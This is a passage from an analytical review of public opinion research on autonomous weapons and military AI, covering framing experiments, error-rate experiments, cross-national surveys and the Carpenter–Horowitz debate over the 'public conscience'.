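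The researchers suggest that some respondents may reason as in an arms race, believing that if AI is powerful and dangerous, their own country can't leave it to its enemies. Gallup's American respondents moved in this direction when asked about rivals building autonomous weapons first. But if this reasoning explained the result, support should also be higher among people who doubt that international rules keep the peace and people who distrust the major powers. In the survey, people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive. Trust in the major powers was barely related to support across the six uses, and people with more trust were more supportive of the autonomous system. The best evidence for the arms-race explanation comes from Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, where people who distrust Russia were more supportive. That difference comes from an exploratory analysis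 and is small, about 0.3 points between no trust in Russia and complete trust.

The authors also suggest that people who know AI well, or regard it as important, may see both large benefits and large dangers in it. The survey didn't measure knowledge of AI or attention to it. Education is a poor substitute for these measures, but the results for education don't support this explanation. People with a master's degree were no more supportive across the six uses and slightly less supportive of the autonomous system.

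Agreement bias could produce the same pattern. Nearly all the statements ran in one direction, so a respondent who leans toward high numbers would score high on benefits, risks, confidence in the international order and support for military AI, whatever they think. The data show signs of this. Taiwanese respondents on average agreed that Taiwan should do everything it can to prevent attacks, including using military force (5.31), and also that military force is never justified (5.48). Ipsos removed people who rushed or gave identical answers throughout a list, but those checks would miss a milder habit of agreeing. Such a habit would also hide some of the link between moral objections and opposition, because the same people would agree with the objection and then rate the weapon highly, so the true link may be stronger than −0.17.

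### Different kinds of opponent

The three statements of principle describe only one way of opposing a weapon. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction, meaning as a matter of right and wrong, and by whether it concerns what the weapon inherently is or what happens when an army uses it. In a 2020 draft with the same title, they named the four resulting types. The names seem to fit these two distinctions as follows, with invented examples.

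| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill" | Moral outcome: "It is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians" |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: "I wouldn't rely on a computer for this" | Operational outcome: "I want whatever wins with the fewest losses" |

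All four people might tell a pollster that they oppose autonomous weapons. If tests then showed that the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the person with the moral-outcome view would have a reason to switch sides without giving up any principle, but the person with the moral instinct would not. Horowitz and Maxey argue that an attitude's stability depends on this combination of conviction and concern, so a poll can find a large majority without measuring how firm it is.

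They tested the scheme on two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, opponents differed in their reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on the protection of civilians. Moral opposition is therefore not always fixed, and campaigners who cite it as proof that the public will never accept these weapons are counting some people who would accept them if they saved civilian lives.

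The scheme also limits what the nine-country survey can show about morality. Jungherr and colleagues deliberately measured only categorical objections. A respondent who opposes autonomous weapons out of concern for civilian deaths could have disagreed that the weapons are unacceptable in themselves, and the survey has no measure of that moral concern.

### Japan, and stories about AI in four countries

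Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, gave Japanese respondents a scenario in which autonomous weapons would cause fewer casualties than soldiers would. Respondents decided for Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B. Sending soldiers would kill or injure 10 of A's combatants, 100 of B's combatants and 100 of B's civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause no casualties for A and 100 in total for B. In June 2022, 48.8% chose the autonomous weapons, 24.0% rejected them and 27.2% found it hard to decide.

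In the Ipsos survey of 2020–21, 59% of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons. The two samples differ, and Arai and Matsumoto kept only 445 of 1,200 responses after checking their quality, so those respondents may have been unusually attentive. But the questions differ far more. Ipsos mentioned no benefits, while Arai and Matsumoto described a cut in total casualties from 210 to 100. Fewer than half of their respondents said yes even with that benefit.

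The scenario did not say how many of B's 100 casualties would be civilians. When Arai and Matsumoto asked, 37% of respondents thought the autonomous weapons would increase civilian casualties, while 34% thought they would reduce them. Among those who expected a reduction, 78% would use the weapons, compared with 41% of those who expected an increase. This difference could mean that people care about outcomes. But the expectations were not randomly assigned, so people who already liked the weapons may have persuaded themselves that the weapons would reduce civilian casualties.

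Supporters most often said that the weapons would spare their own side's combatants (47%), ahead of sparing the other side's civilians (36%). Among the smaller group who refused, 49% said that killing by machines violates human dignity, 30% that machines cannot be held responsible for accidents, and only 12% that the technology might fail. Many people who refused the weapons even on favourable terms thus seem to have the moral instinct in Horowitz and Maxey's scheme. Women's odds of choosing the weapons were 0.44 times men's, while age made no clear difference.

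Of the same people, 57% would use remotely operated weapons, eight points more than would use autonomous ones. Arai and Matsumoto call this gap insignificant and suggest that citizens see no difference between the two. But with 445 people answering both questions, a gap of that size would normally be statistically significant, so it is better read as a modest preference for human control. Support for autonomous weapons was higher, at 58%, when the scenario had Japan defending itself.

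Japanese answers look different again in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, a survey by Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024). YouGov questioned about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents said which kinds of stories about AI in war they knew, such as machines rising up against their makers, and whether these had influenced their thinking about regulation. The survey did not measure support. Many respondents could also explain their answers in their own words, and the researchers looked for themes in these explanations but did not analyse them statistically.

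When asked how popular culture had influenced their views on regulation, respondents most often wrote that they did not know (76% of Japanese, 58% of French, 50% of Indian and 42% of American respondents). Those who gave an opinion mostly saw AI negatively and favoured regulation. Indians were more positive, and some wrote that AI would help their army protect people or reduce loss of life. Bode and colleagues note that Ipsos similarly found India to be the only country with majority support for autonomous weapons, at 56% in the last survey. Some Japanese respondents rejected war altogether. Many people, especially in the United States, were more worried about humans using AI for bad purposes than about machines rebelling.

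These results are weak grounds for ranking nations by their attitudes. YouGov's partner translated some of the answers, and about 15% of the Indian replies on regulation were unusable, including some that appeared to come from a chatbot. The study is more useful as a reason for caution about the numbers in other surveys, because a Japanese respondent who has to choose a rating or an option may well choose one even if they would have nothing to say when asked for a view.

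### Why these respondents look more permissive than Americans on the phone

In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll by telephone that they opposed the military using AI to select targets. A few weeks earlier, Americans in the nine-country survey had rated AI that identifies potential targets an average of 4.85 out of 7. Several features of the surveys could explain why one result looks like opposition and the other like approval.

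Different sampling methods may explain part of the gap. Quinnipiac called a random sample, while Ipsos used an opt-in panel. If the panel's members are unusually fond of technology, their ratings will be too high, since views of AI's benefits are the best predictor of support. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Judging by the coefficients for lethal uses, the panel would have to be about 1.7 points too positive about AI's benefits, on a seven-point scale, to raise an average rating from 4 to 4.85. Online respondents are also not always permissive. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) describes an online survey the firm conducted for ITIF, which reported that 54% of respondents were "very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement.

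Wording probably matters more. The phrase "identify potential targets for future air strikes" leaves time for a person to decide, while "select military targets" can mean that the machine has decided. The American panel's answers also depended heavily on the question, since the same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Other questions make people more likely to favor restrictions. In its March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Morning Consult (2026) asked whether the military should have safeguards against AI being used for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons". Two-thirds said yes, but people who worried about only one of these uses had no way to say which.

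The different answer scales make the two results hard to compare. Quinnipiac offered only support and opposition, while Ipsos panelists could choose a neutral 4, and about a fifth of the American panelists gave no rating for the item on targets. An average also does not show how many people disapprove. If half of a group answers 3 and the other half answers 7, the average is 5, even though half the group disapproves. Jungherr and colleagues do not report how many people chose each number, so nobody can convert the average of 4.85 into a percentage in favour.

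Events may also have affected the answers. Nearly all of the nine-country interviews took place before the strikes on Iran began on February 28, while Quinnipiac's took place three weeks into the war. By early March, more than half of American voters opposed the military action, according to Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Military Action Against Iran* (2026). Since doves are less supportive of military AI, people who disliked the war may have come to dislike the technology used in it. Separating these explanations would require asking each half of one random sample a different version of the question at the same time.

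## Experiments that change how the weapon is described

A small addition to a question about AI weapons can make supporters outnumber opponents, as Gallup found when it added the condition that other nations build the weapons first. Such framing effects can come from a new name, a reminder or new information, but only a shift caused by a name is plainly a bias.

A questionnaire may call the same machine a "killer robot" or an "autonomous weapon system". If both names carry the same information, people have no reason to judge the machine differently, and someone who would ban it under one name but buy it under the other must be wrong in at least one case. Calling it a "defensive system", however, also gives readers information about the weapon's purpose.

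A question can also remind respondents of a consideration, for instance that a machine could replace a soldier who might die. Respondents know that soldiers die in wars but may not think of it in the few seconds they spend on a question. A person who changes their answer after the reminder may have corrected an oversight. The reminder misleads if it is selective, as when a questionnaire mentions soldiers' lives and omits civilians'. Calling the result biased therefore requires a view of what a fair question would mention, and supporters and opponents of the weapons disagree about that.

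A question can also supply new facts, such as that a weapon outperforms the alternatives or that a rival already has it. People who care about results should change their answers when the facts change, and experiments that lower a machine's stated error rate depend on this. But the facts in a survey experiment are often invented. If people support a weapon after reading that nothing else works as well, their answers show what they would think of such a weapon, but show little about their view of the weapons armies can buy now.

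### "Killer robots" and science fiction

Carpenter's 2013 survey is the clearest test of whether a name changes people's answers, and it found no significant effect of alarming language. As Carpenter explained on Duck of Minerva, half of the 1,000 respondents said how they felt about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In the question about a treaty, half read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than creating it.

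The survey was too small to detect a modest difference, and it was also a mild test of the name. Every respondent had just read that the machines choose targets and fire without a human, so nobody had to infer this from the name. "Killer robots" appeared only in the campaign's title, and Millar and Moon (2015) point out in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that respondents could easily pass over the word "killer" there. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Carpenter had considered that the label might frighten some people and make the subject seem like a comic book to others. The survey therefore shows that an alarming name adds little once people know what the weapon does, but a headline about killer robots with no explanation could still have an effect.

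Some critics blame films rather than campaigners. Millar and Moon use the term "Terminator bias" for the possibility that people who know nothing about autonomous weapons answer with a film robot in mind. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the influence of science fiction in a 2018 article, which they summarised on Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had film robots freshly in mind.

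Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The label result seems to be a closer analysis of Carpenter's earlier test, so it probably shouldn't count as a second, independent null result. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers.

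Young and Carpenter did not assign people to watch films, so heavy viewers may differ from others in other ways. The effect of question order on these viewers is better evidence because the order was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample. The null result for everyone else is also limited, because a list of film titles is a weak reminder and would change nothing if most Americans already picture the Terminator when they read about autonomous weapons. The experiment can rule out a large effect of being reminded of films, but it cannot measure how decades of watching them have shaped people's idea of a robot.

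### Protecting troops and outperforming alternatives

Horowitz's 2016 article in *Research & Politics* tested descriptions of the weapon's purpose and performance rather than its name. He asked some American respondents only whether they approved of the United States developing autonomous weapons, a question much like Carpenter's. Of these, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure, according to Carpenter's critique on Duck of Minerva. Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit rather than a representative group), but like Carpenter he found more opponents than supporters.

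Other respondents read about a use for the weapons as well. Millar and Moon reprint one version, in which the weapons would serve "to protect US military personnel on naval ships and military bases" and would do so better than other options. Horowitz crossed two purposes with two levels of performance:

| | More effective than other options | No more effective than other options |
|---|---|---|
| **Protects US forces** | Guards ships and bases, and does it better | Guards ships and bases, but no better |
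| **Attacks** | Strikes enemies, and does it better | Strikes enemies, but no better |

Crossing purpose with performance shows whether people respond to either one or only to the combination. Horowitz found that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and concluded that opposition to them depends on context. Carpenter wrote that the prompts made people "somewhat less averse", while Rosendorf and colleagues say in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that opposition weakens substantially when the weapons offer superior military utility.

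Carpenter also pointed out that 50% remained opposed after the prompts, and took this as proof of how reluctant Americans are to let machines kill. But 48% opposed the weapons when asked without the prompts, so the 50% can't come from a group in which the prompts reduced opposition. It may come from one of the less favourable versions, such as a weapon that attacks and is no better than the alternatives. It doesn't show that half of Americans would reject a superior weapon guarding their own sailors.

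The sentence about ships and bases reminds people of soldiers' lives, but it also changes the weapon being described. A gun on a warship that fires at incoming attackers is less likely to hit civilians than a drone that searches a town, so a respondent could reasonably approve of the gun and reject the drone. Part of what looks like people being swayed by a prompt may therefore be a sensible distinction between two uses.

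### What Carpenter and Horowitz disagree about

Horowitz and Carpenter agree that how a weapon is described changes people's answers, but they disagree about what this means for the Martens Clause. Horowitz had written that it was too early to say, based on public opposition, that autonomous weapons violate the "public conscience". Carpenter replied that the experiment had not measured conscience. In her view, conscience holds people back from doing what would be useful, so a question that stresses usefulness measures when people abandon their moral starting point. She later wrote in a comment under Horowitz's reply that the survey asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

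Carpenter compared the issue to torture. Some Americans who otherwise oppose torture accept it if told that a bomb is about to go off and torture is certain to work. Yet research she cites found that a majority remained opposed throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when surveys used such scenarios. A moral rule can therefore survive even if some people would break it in an emergency.

Carpenter also objected that Horowitz's prompts all favoured the weapons. No respondent read that the weapons might kill civilians, malfunction or make wars more likely, although people in her survey had raised these fears unprompted. She cited research in which people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on how many civilians would die. Carpenter had criticised the original nuclear study for ignoring civilian deaths, but a reader commented under the post that the study had varied them.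 In that study, 39% still preferred a nuclear strike that was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100.

Horowitz answered that he had included versions in which the weapons were no more effective than others. In the longer text of his reply, on Duck of Minerva, he conceded that none had the weapons performing worse. He had left that out because Carpenter had already found opposition, and he wanted to see whether it would hold up against favourable information. His reason is sound for testing how firm the opposition is, but the experiment can't show whether supporters would have changed their minds just as readily after reading about dead civilians.

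His main counter-argument was that a bare question is not neutral either. It mixes views of autonomy with views of weapons, and it asks for an opinion on something most people have hardly considered. In politics, people hear about a new weapon from officials, campaigners and journalists, who all frame it in some way. An experiment that imitates this framing can suggest how opinion would move in a real debate.

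Horowitz is right that bare questions are weak, but his experiment does not fix the problem, because every version describes an autonomous weapon. To isolate the effect of autonomy, a researcher would have to describe a remote-controlled weapon in the same ways and compare support for the two. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sentence about protecting troops raises support for an autonomous weapon from 40% to 55%. If it also raises support for a remote-controlled weapon from 60% to 75%, the gap stays at 20 points, so people like protecting troops but object to autonomy as much as before. If support for the remote-controlled weapon rises only from 60% to 62%, the gap shrinks to seven points, so the objection to autonomy has weakened. A researcher who asked only about autonomous weapons could not tell these cases apart. Horowitz listed comparisons with other weapons among the studies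 still to be done.

The philosopher Peter Asaro had raised a similar objection to earlier survey results that Horowitz presented at the United Nations. In *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (2015), he argued that the questions confused a wish to protect troops with an opinion on autonomy. Millar and Moon illustrate the problem with a question on whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People can say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have an opinion on terrorism. The same problem arose with ordinary drones. After a 2012 poll found approval of drone strikes on terrorist suspects, the Washington Post ran the headline "The American Public Loves Drones", but Millar and Moon suggest that the public may have loved eliminating terrorist suspects rather than the drones themselves.

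They conclude that surveys on whether autonomous weapons are permissible should avoid mentioning uses, except to say that a weapon is more effective than all others, since that distinguishes it from other weapons. Their advice makes sense for a survey about a complete ban. But governments could instead allow ship defences and forbid drones that hunt people in cities, and someone weighing those rules needs to know what people think of each use.

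A study by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use*, separated people's reactions to a weapon from their reactions to its effects. Americans judged military strikes that varied in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. They preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if that made success somewhat less likely. But the type of weapon still mattered when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Aversion to a weapon can therefore reflect more than the damage people expect it to do.

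Carpenter's argument about the Martens Clause is partly right. Support for a hypothetical, superior weapon is not evidence that people approve of autonomous weapons today, and a single poll result that shifts with a prompt doesn't show that no moral norm exists. But she separates morality from usefulness too sharply. A government that sends soldiers into danger arguably has a moral duty to protect them, so a person who accepts an autonomous weapon to keep soldiers safe may be following their conscience. Horowitz similarly argued that weighing costs and benefits can be part of a moral judgment. His later work with Maxey supports this, since some of the Americans who held their views as moral convictions cared mainly about outcomes.

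The torture comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on a majority that stays opposed under pressure, and only 48% of respondents were opposed in Horowitz's bare question. His caution about claiming to speak for the public conscience therefore seems justified, though more because opinion was already divided than because of the prompts. He applied the same standard to claims that the public conscience permits the weapons.

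### Rivals, allies and enemies

Many politicians who favour AI weapons argue that other countries will have them anyway. An earlier survey of American internet users by Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that this argument increases support. Thirty percent wanted AI technologies developed for warfare and 39% did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing them, 45% were in favour and 25% against. That 15-point rise in support is close to Gallup's 14, although Brookings asked about AI in warfare generally and Gallup about autonomous weapons.

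*AI on the Battlefield*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, included an experiment on lethal autonomous weapons. Some respondents were told that rivals were already developing the weapons, and others that allies were. Both pieces of information increased support. Support also correlated with liking AI in general, having favourable views of militarism and American dominance, and seeing other countries as competitors. The study concludes that worries about security can override opposition to weapons that people otherwise treat as taboo.

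That explanation is incomplete, because hearing about allied weapons also made Americans more favourable, even though a British or French autonomous weapon does not threaten the United States. Some may have inferred that the technology works, or that it must be acceptable if friendly democracies are building it. Others may not want their country to fall behind anyone. News about a rival's weapons could have the same effects, so fear may not fully explain the shift among people who heard it.

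The same experiment found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to have a weapon while others have it and still want an agreement that restricts everyone. Governments have often taken this position in arms control. The finding also casts doubt on Horowitz's remark to students, quoted in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are developing the technology. A quarter of those Brookings surveyed remained opposed in that case. Some of those who changed their minds may have kept their qualms but decided that the danger outweighed them.

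How the enemy is described might also matter. Millar and Moon warn that the word "terrorist" can make people angry, and that angry people want retribution with whatever weapon is available. They cite a laboratory study in which people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. In the four-country experiment in *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues had some respondents read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons. Describing the enemy as terrorists therefore probably did not, by itself, inflate support in earlier experiments, including the one set in Nigeria. But an aggressive state may make people just as angry as terrorists do, so the result does not show that anger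 is irrelevant.

### Drone strikes in Italy, Poland and Germany

Experiments on remote-controlled drones have gone further in telling respondents about drawbacks as well as benefits. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in 2022, with two surveys in Italy and one each in Poland and Germany. Respondents read an invented news report in which al-Qaeda, from bases in Yemen, had tried to bomb one of their country's airliners. In one version, the government planned to send paratroopers. In another, it planned to fire missiles from drones. A third version described the same drone strike and added that using drones would put none of the country's military personnel at risk. Respondents then rated from 1 to 7 whether the attack should go ahead, and how likely it was to kill members of their own armed forces.

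The averages across all four surveys were as follows.

| Planned attack | Should go ahead | Likely to kill own personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with the statement that no personnel are at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

People understood that drones are safer for their own side, and the added statement strengthened this belief, but their support barely changed. The difference in support between paratroopers and drones was about a ninth of a standard deviation and came mostly from Poland. In Germany it was not statistically significant. Alparone and colleagues suggest that avoiding military deaths may matter more to Americans, after Vietnam and decades of later wars, but they say that only a matching experiment in the United States could confirm this. The scenarios also differ, because Horowitz's weapon defends troops already in danger, while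 the government in the European study can keep its soldiers safe by not attacking.

Two further versions kept the statement about the troops' safety and added a drawback. One said that drone strikes have often killed civilians, the other that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed ones. Each drawback lowered support by more than switching from paratroopers to drones had raised it. The article is inconsistent about the effect of mentioning civilian deaths, reporting a fall of more than one point in every survey but also an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, which would be only about 0.6 points on this scale. The smaller figure fits the researchers' description of the effect as small to moderate. Either way, support for drones ended up below support for paratroopers, although respondents read nothing about civilians the paratroopers might kill.

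This gives some support to Carpenter's complaint that prompts favourable to a weapon are one-sided. When Europeans read about both a benefit to their soldiers and a harm to civilians, the harm had more influence. The order may have contributed to this, since the harm always came last. And because a human pilot controls these drones, the experiment can't show whether people would weigh civilian deaths the same way if a machine chose the target.

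The researchers also infer that the spread of drones could meet little public resistance, but their data don't support this well. The average rating of the drone strike was neutral, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so many respondents must have opposed the strike even without reading about its drawbacks.

### One text and an immediate answer

All these experiments record what people say shortly after reading a few sentences, which some respondents will have skimmed. Alparone and colleagues did not check whether people remembered the text, so their results show the average effect of displaying it, even to people who paid no attention. The effect on careful readers was probably larger. The ratings of danger to military personnel are a partial check, since they fell when the text said that nobody would be at risk, but there is no such check for the sentence about civilians.

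In a real debate, people who hear a defence minister say that autonomous weapons save soldiers will soon hear a campaigner say that the weapons kill children. A fuller experiment would give one group the minister's argument, another the campaigner's, a third both and a fourth neither. If the two arguments cancelled out, even a large effect of one alone would be of little use in predicting where opinion would settle. The European versions that combine a benefit with a drawback come closest to this design, but no group read about a drawback alone.

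There is little evidence on how long such effects last. The effect of a reminder about soldiers may fade within a day, while news that a rival has deployed a weapon could stay with someone for years. Researchers could find out by interviewing the same people again after some weeks, along with a comparison group that never read the text. They would need this group because many people's answers about AI change within a few months even without an experiment.

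News events can also weaken an experiment by making the information it provides familiar. An American who read in 2015 that other countries were developing autonomous weapons may have learned something new. A participant today may already know about Russia's V2U or have followed the war in Iran, and so may give the same answer with or without the added sentence about other countries. The experiment could therefore find a smaller effect today even if people care about rivals as much as before, because the comparison group would already have heard the news.

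## Experiments that change the machine's error rate

Some people may oppose autonomous weapons only because they expect a machine to kill more civilians by mistake than a human pilot would. Researchers can test this by telling respondents how often each weapon makes such mistakes. If that is their only reason, their opposition should disappear when they are told that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the pilot. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a detailed test of this kind in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a June 2022 survey experiment on 999 Americans.

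### Two drones and five versions of a text

Respondents chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria. Every version of the text said that the strike would keep the force's own troops safe but might kill civilians mistaken for targets, so even respondents who read no figures had read about that risk before they chose.

Four of the five groups read figures on this risk, presented as data from earlier operations. In two of these groups, the risk was the same for both drones, and one of the two also read about accountable officers. The piloted drone's risk was modestly higher in another group and much higher in the last. The researchers kept the percentages low because respondents might have judged a strike to be indiscriminate if it was likely to kill many civilians, whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on data suggesting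 that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

Respondents then said which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" had to pick one anyway, and the main results use respondents' final choices.

### Converting the results into shares

When given no figures on risk, 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone. Stating that the risks were equal multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.01. Giving the drone a modest risk advantage multiplied the odds by a further 10.24. Increasing that advantage from modest to large multiplied them by another 1.24, a change small enough to be due to chance.

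Each odds ratio compares one group with the group before it, so the later shares can be calculated from the first group's 7%. That group's odds are 7/93, or 0.075. Multiplying by 2.01 gives the second group's odds, 0.151. Dividing odds by one plus the odds converts them to a share, in this case 13%. Multiplying by 10.24 gives the third group odds of 1.55, or 61%, and multiplying by 1.24 gives the fourth group odds of 1.92, or 66%.

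These shares are slightly too low because the starting figure of 7% is rounded. The article's sample sizes imply how many people were in each group, and only one set of head counts fits both the group sizes and the odds ratios. Those counts give more accurate shares and also reproduce the significance levels the article reports for these steps.

| What the group read | People | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
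|---|---|---|---|
| No figures on risk | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal risk | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal risk, and officers answer for unlawful deaths | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Risk modestly higher with the piloted drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Risk much higher with the piloted drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

The last two groups differed by five points, but with about 200 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about 14. The result therefore does not prove that people ignore the size of the machine's advantage.

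The doubling at equal risk is also less robust than the jump from 14% to 62%, which held up in every check. The doubling was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who could not recall the percentage they had read, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the American population.

### Why a small advantage changed so many choices

When the two drones were equally likely to kill civilians by mistake, 86% chose the one with a human pilot. If these respondents accepted the figures, they can't have preferred a human only because they believed machines make more mistakes. But for many, the preference was weak. When people must choose between two equal options, even a slight preference decides their answer, and a slight disadvantage in the preferred option can reverse it.

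The table can be read as a rough distribution of how much safer the machine has to be before people choose it. About 14% accept it at equal risk, another 48% require some advantage but accept a modest one, and about 5% require a large one. The remaining third choose the human pilot even after reading that this makes the mistaken killing of civilians much more likely. This reading assumes that respondents believed the text and that the groups are interchangeable, which random assignment justifies on average.

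The text may also have made the choice too simple. The drones differed in who selects the target and how often civilians are mistaken for insurgents, and the text gave numbers only for the second. Respondents who wanted to give a sensible answer could pick the drone with the lower number, which would also explain why the size of the gap seemed to matter little. Carpenter's complaint about Horowitz's prompts, in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), could apply to these percentages too, although a lower risk to civilians is itself a moral reason to choose a weapon.

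### What people assume when nobody gives them a figure

The experiment shows that error rates can change people's choices. To find out what people believed beforehand, Rosendorf and colleagues gave 300 other Americans the version without figures and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the risk of misidentifying targets at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many of the people who chose a human pilot in the main experiment were therefore probably trying to avoid mistakes, which isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

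People who rated the machine as more accurate were more likely to choose it, with an odds ratio of 1.036, apparently for each percentage point in the machine's favour. Over the average gap of 18 points, the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.9 (1.036^18), close to the doubling in the main experiment when the text declared the risks equal. Both calculations suggest that the expected difference in mistakes accounts for only a small part of the 93% who chose the pilot. Even people who estimated equal risks usually preferred the piloted drone.

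Both guesses are also several times higher than the one-in-eight figure the researchers used to help set their percentages, although the share of civilians among the dead isn't quite the same as the risk of misidentification. The figures in the experiment therefore probably did more than remove the gap between the drones. Respondents may also have concluded from them that both drones were safer than they had thought, and that armies had already used the autonomous one in operations. Any of these effects could explain the small rise from 7% to 14%.

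In the group without figures, most people who preferred the human pilot mentioned mistakes or unreliable technology when asked why. Others objected on principle, saying for example that killing "needs to be done by human hands". In Carpenter's 2013 survey, opponents sometimes mentioned malfunctions, but the vast majority gave moral and humanitarian reasons, according to Good Authority. The results may differ because Carpenter asked about a type of weapon in general, while the 2022 respondents had just read that a particular strike might hit the wrong people.

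### Naming a responsible officer

About half of the opponents in the last Ipsos survey worried that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable. If that worry drives opposition, a promise that officers will answer for unlawful deaths should increase support. In the experiment, the promise made no significant difference: 16% chose the autonomous drone after reading it and 14% chose the drone without it. Rosendorf and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 people and again found no effect.

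The promise may not have convinced anyone. In the larger survey, 57% said that it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. Respondents who had read about accountable officers were no less likely to say so. If the text didn't change their beliefs about accountability, the experiment couldn't test the effect of those beliefs.

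Two other results are better evidence that accountability played little part in this choice. People who saw a greater accountability problem with the autonomous drone were no less likely to choose it, and only eight of the 216 people in the group without figures mentioned responsibility in their own words. Accountability may still matter more to people after civilians have died, when there is someone to blame, than when they are choosing a weapon.

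### Dignity

No improvement in accuracy would answer the objection that killing by machines violates human dignity, so Rosendorf and colleagues measured support for this objection as a lasting attitude and did not try to change it. A month after the experiment, 836 of the respondents returned and rated three statements on a six-point scale. The statements were that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that an invented plan to let an autonomous "execution module" put prisoners to death would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods.

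People with a higher average dignity score were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, although this link disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample. Among respondents who had read that the machine made fewer mistakes, dignity scores no longer predicted the choice with statistical significance. The researchers conclude that people set their concern for dignity aside when the machine is even modestly more accurate. That is plausible given how many chose it. But a weak link is hard to detect when 836 people are split among the groups, so it may still exist in the groups where it was not significant.

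The measure is rather crude because its average gives equal weight to the belief that captured terrorists deserve decent treatment and the belief that only humans should kill humans. Someone can hold the first belief without any view on machines. The second is much closer to the objection that a machine may not decide to kill, and on its own it might have predicted the choice better than the average did.

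In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer program and being killed by a remote pilot. Yet 41% said that killing by the program was less ethical, and those people were more likely to prefer the piloted drone. None of the written explanations in the main experiment mentioned dignity. Many people seem to object morally to the machine without seeing this as a matter of the victim's dignity, so a survey about dignity alone would miss their objection.

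Respondents in the same survey also compared the drones on eight aspects. When all eight were considered together, expected mistakes, expected military success and the ethics of the killing predicted the choice of drone, but legal accountability, moral responsibility, dignity, cost and whether leaders would feel freer to use force did not. This analysis covered only about 160 people, so it could easily have missed smaller influences.

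### The same test in four countries

All of these respondents were Americans. According to Peace Research Center Prague, the preregistered four-country experiment *Mind over Metal* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany and China responded to information about targeting risks much as Americans did, but that Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

The sensitivity to error rates is therefore probably not unique to Americans. The higher support in China also fits the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Countries can respond similarly to information and remain just as far apart, so the finding gives no reason to expect better machines to bring national opinions closer together.

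### Weapons that people dislike whatever the outcome

Better results do much less to overcome people's aversion to some weapons. The experiment on weapon types in Allison, Herzog and Sukin's *Too brutal for war* (2026) shows how strong that aversion is. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults each compared ten pairs of strikes on a Chinese or Russian arms factory during a conflict with Japan. The researchers randomly varied the target country, weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This design, a conjoint experiment, lets them estimate the effect of each feature while the others stay the same.

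Respondents rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). The table shows how much the average rating changed with each feature.

| Change to the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one | −0.91 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
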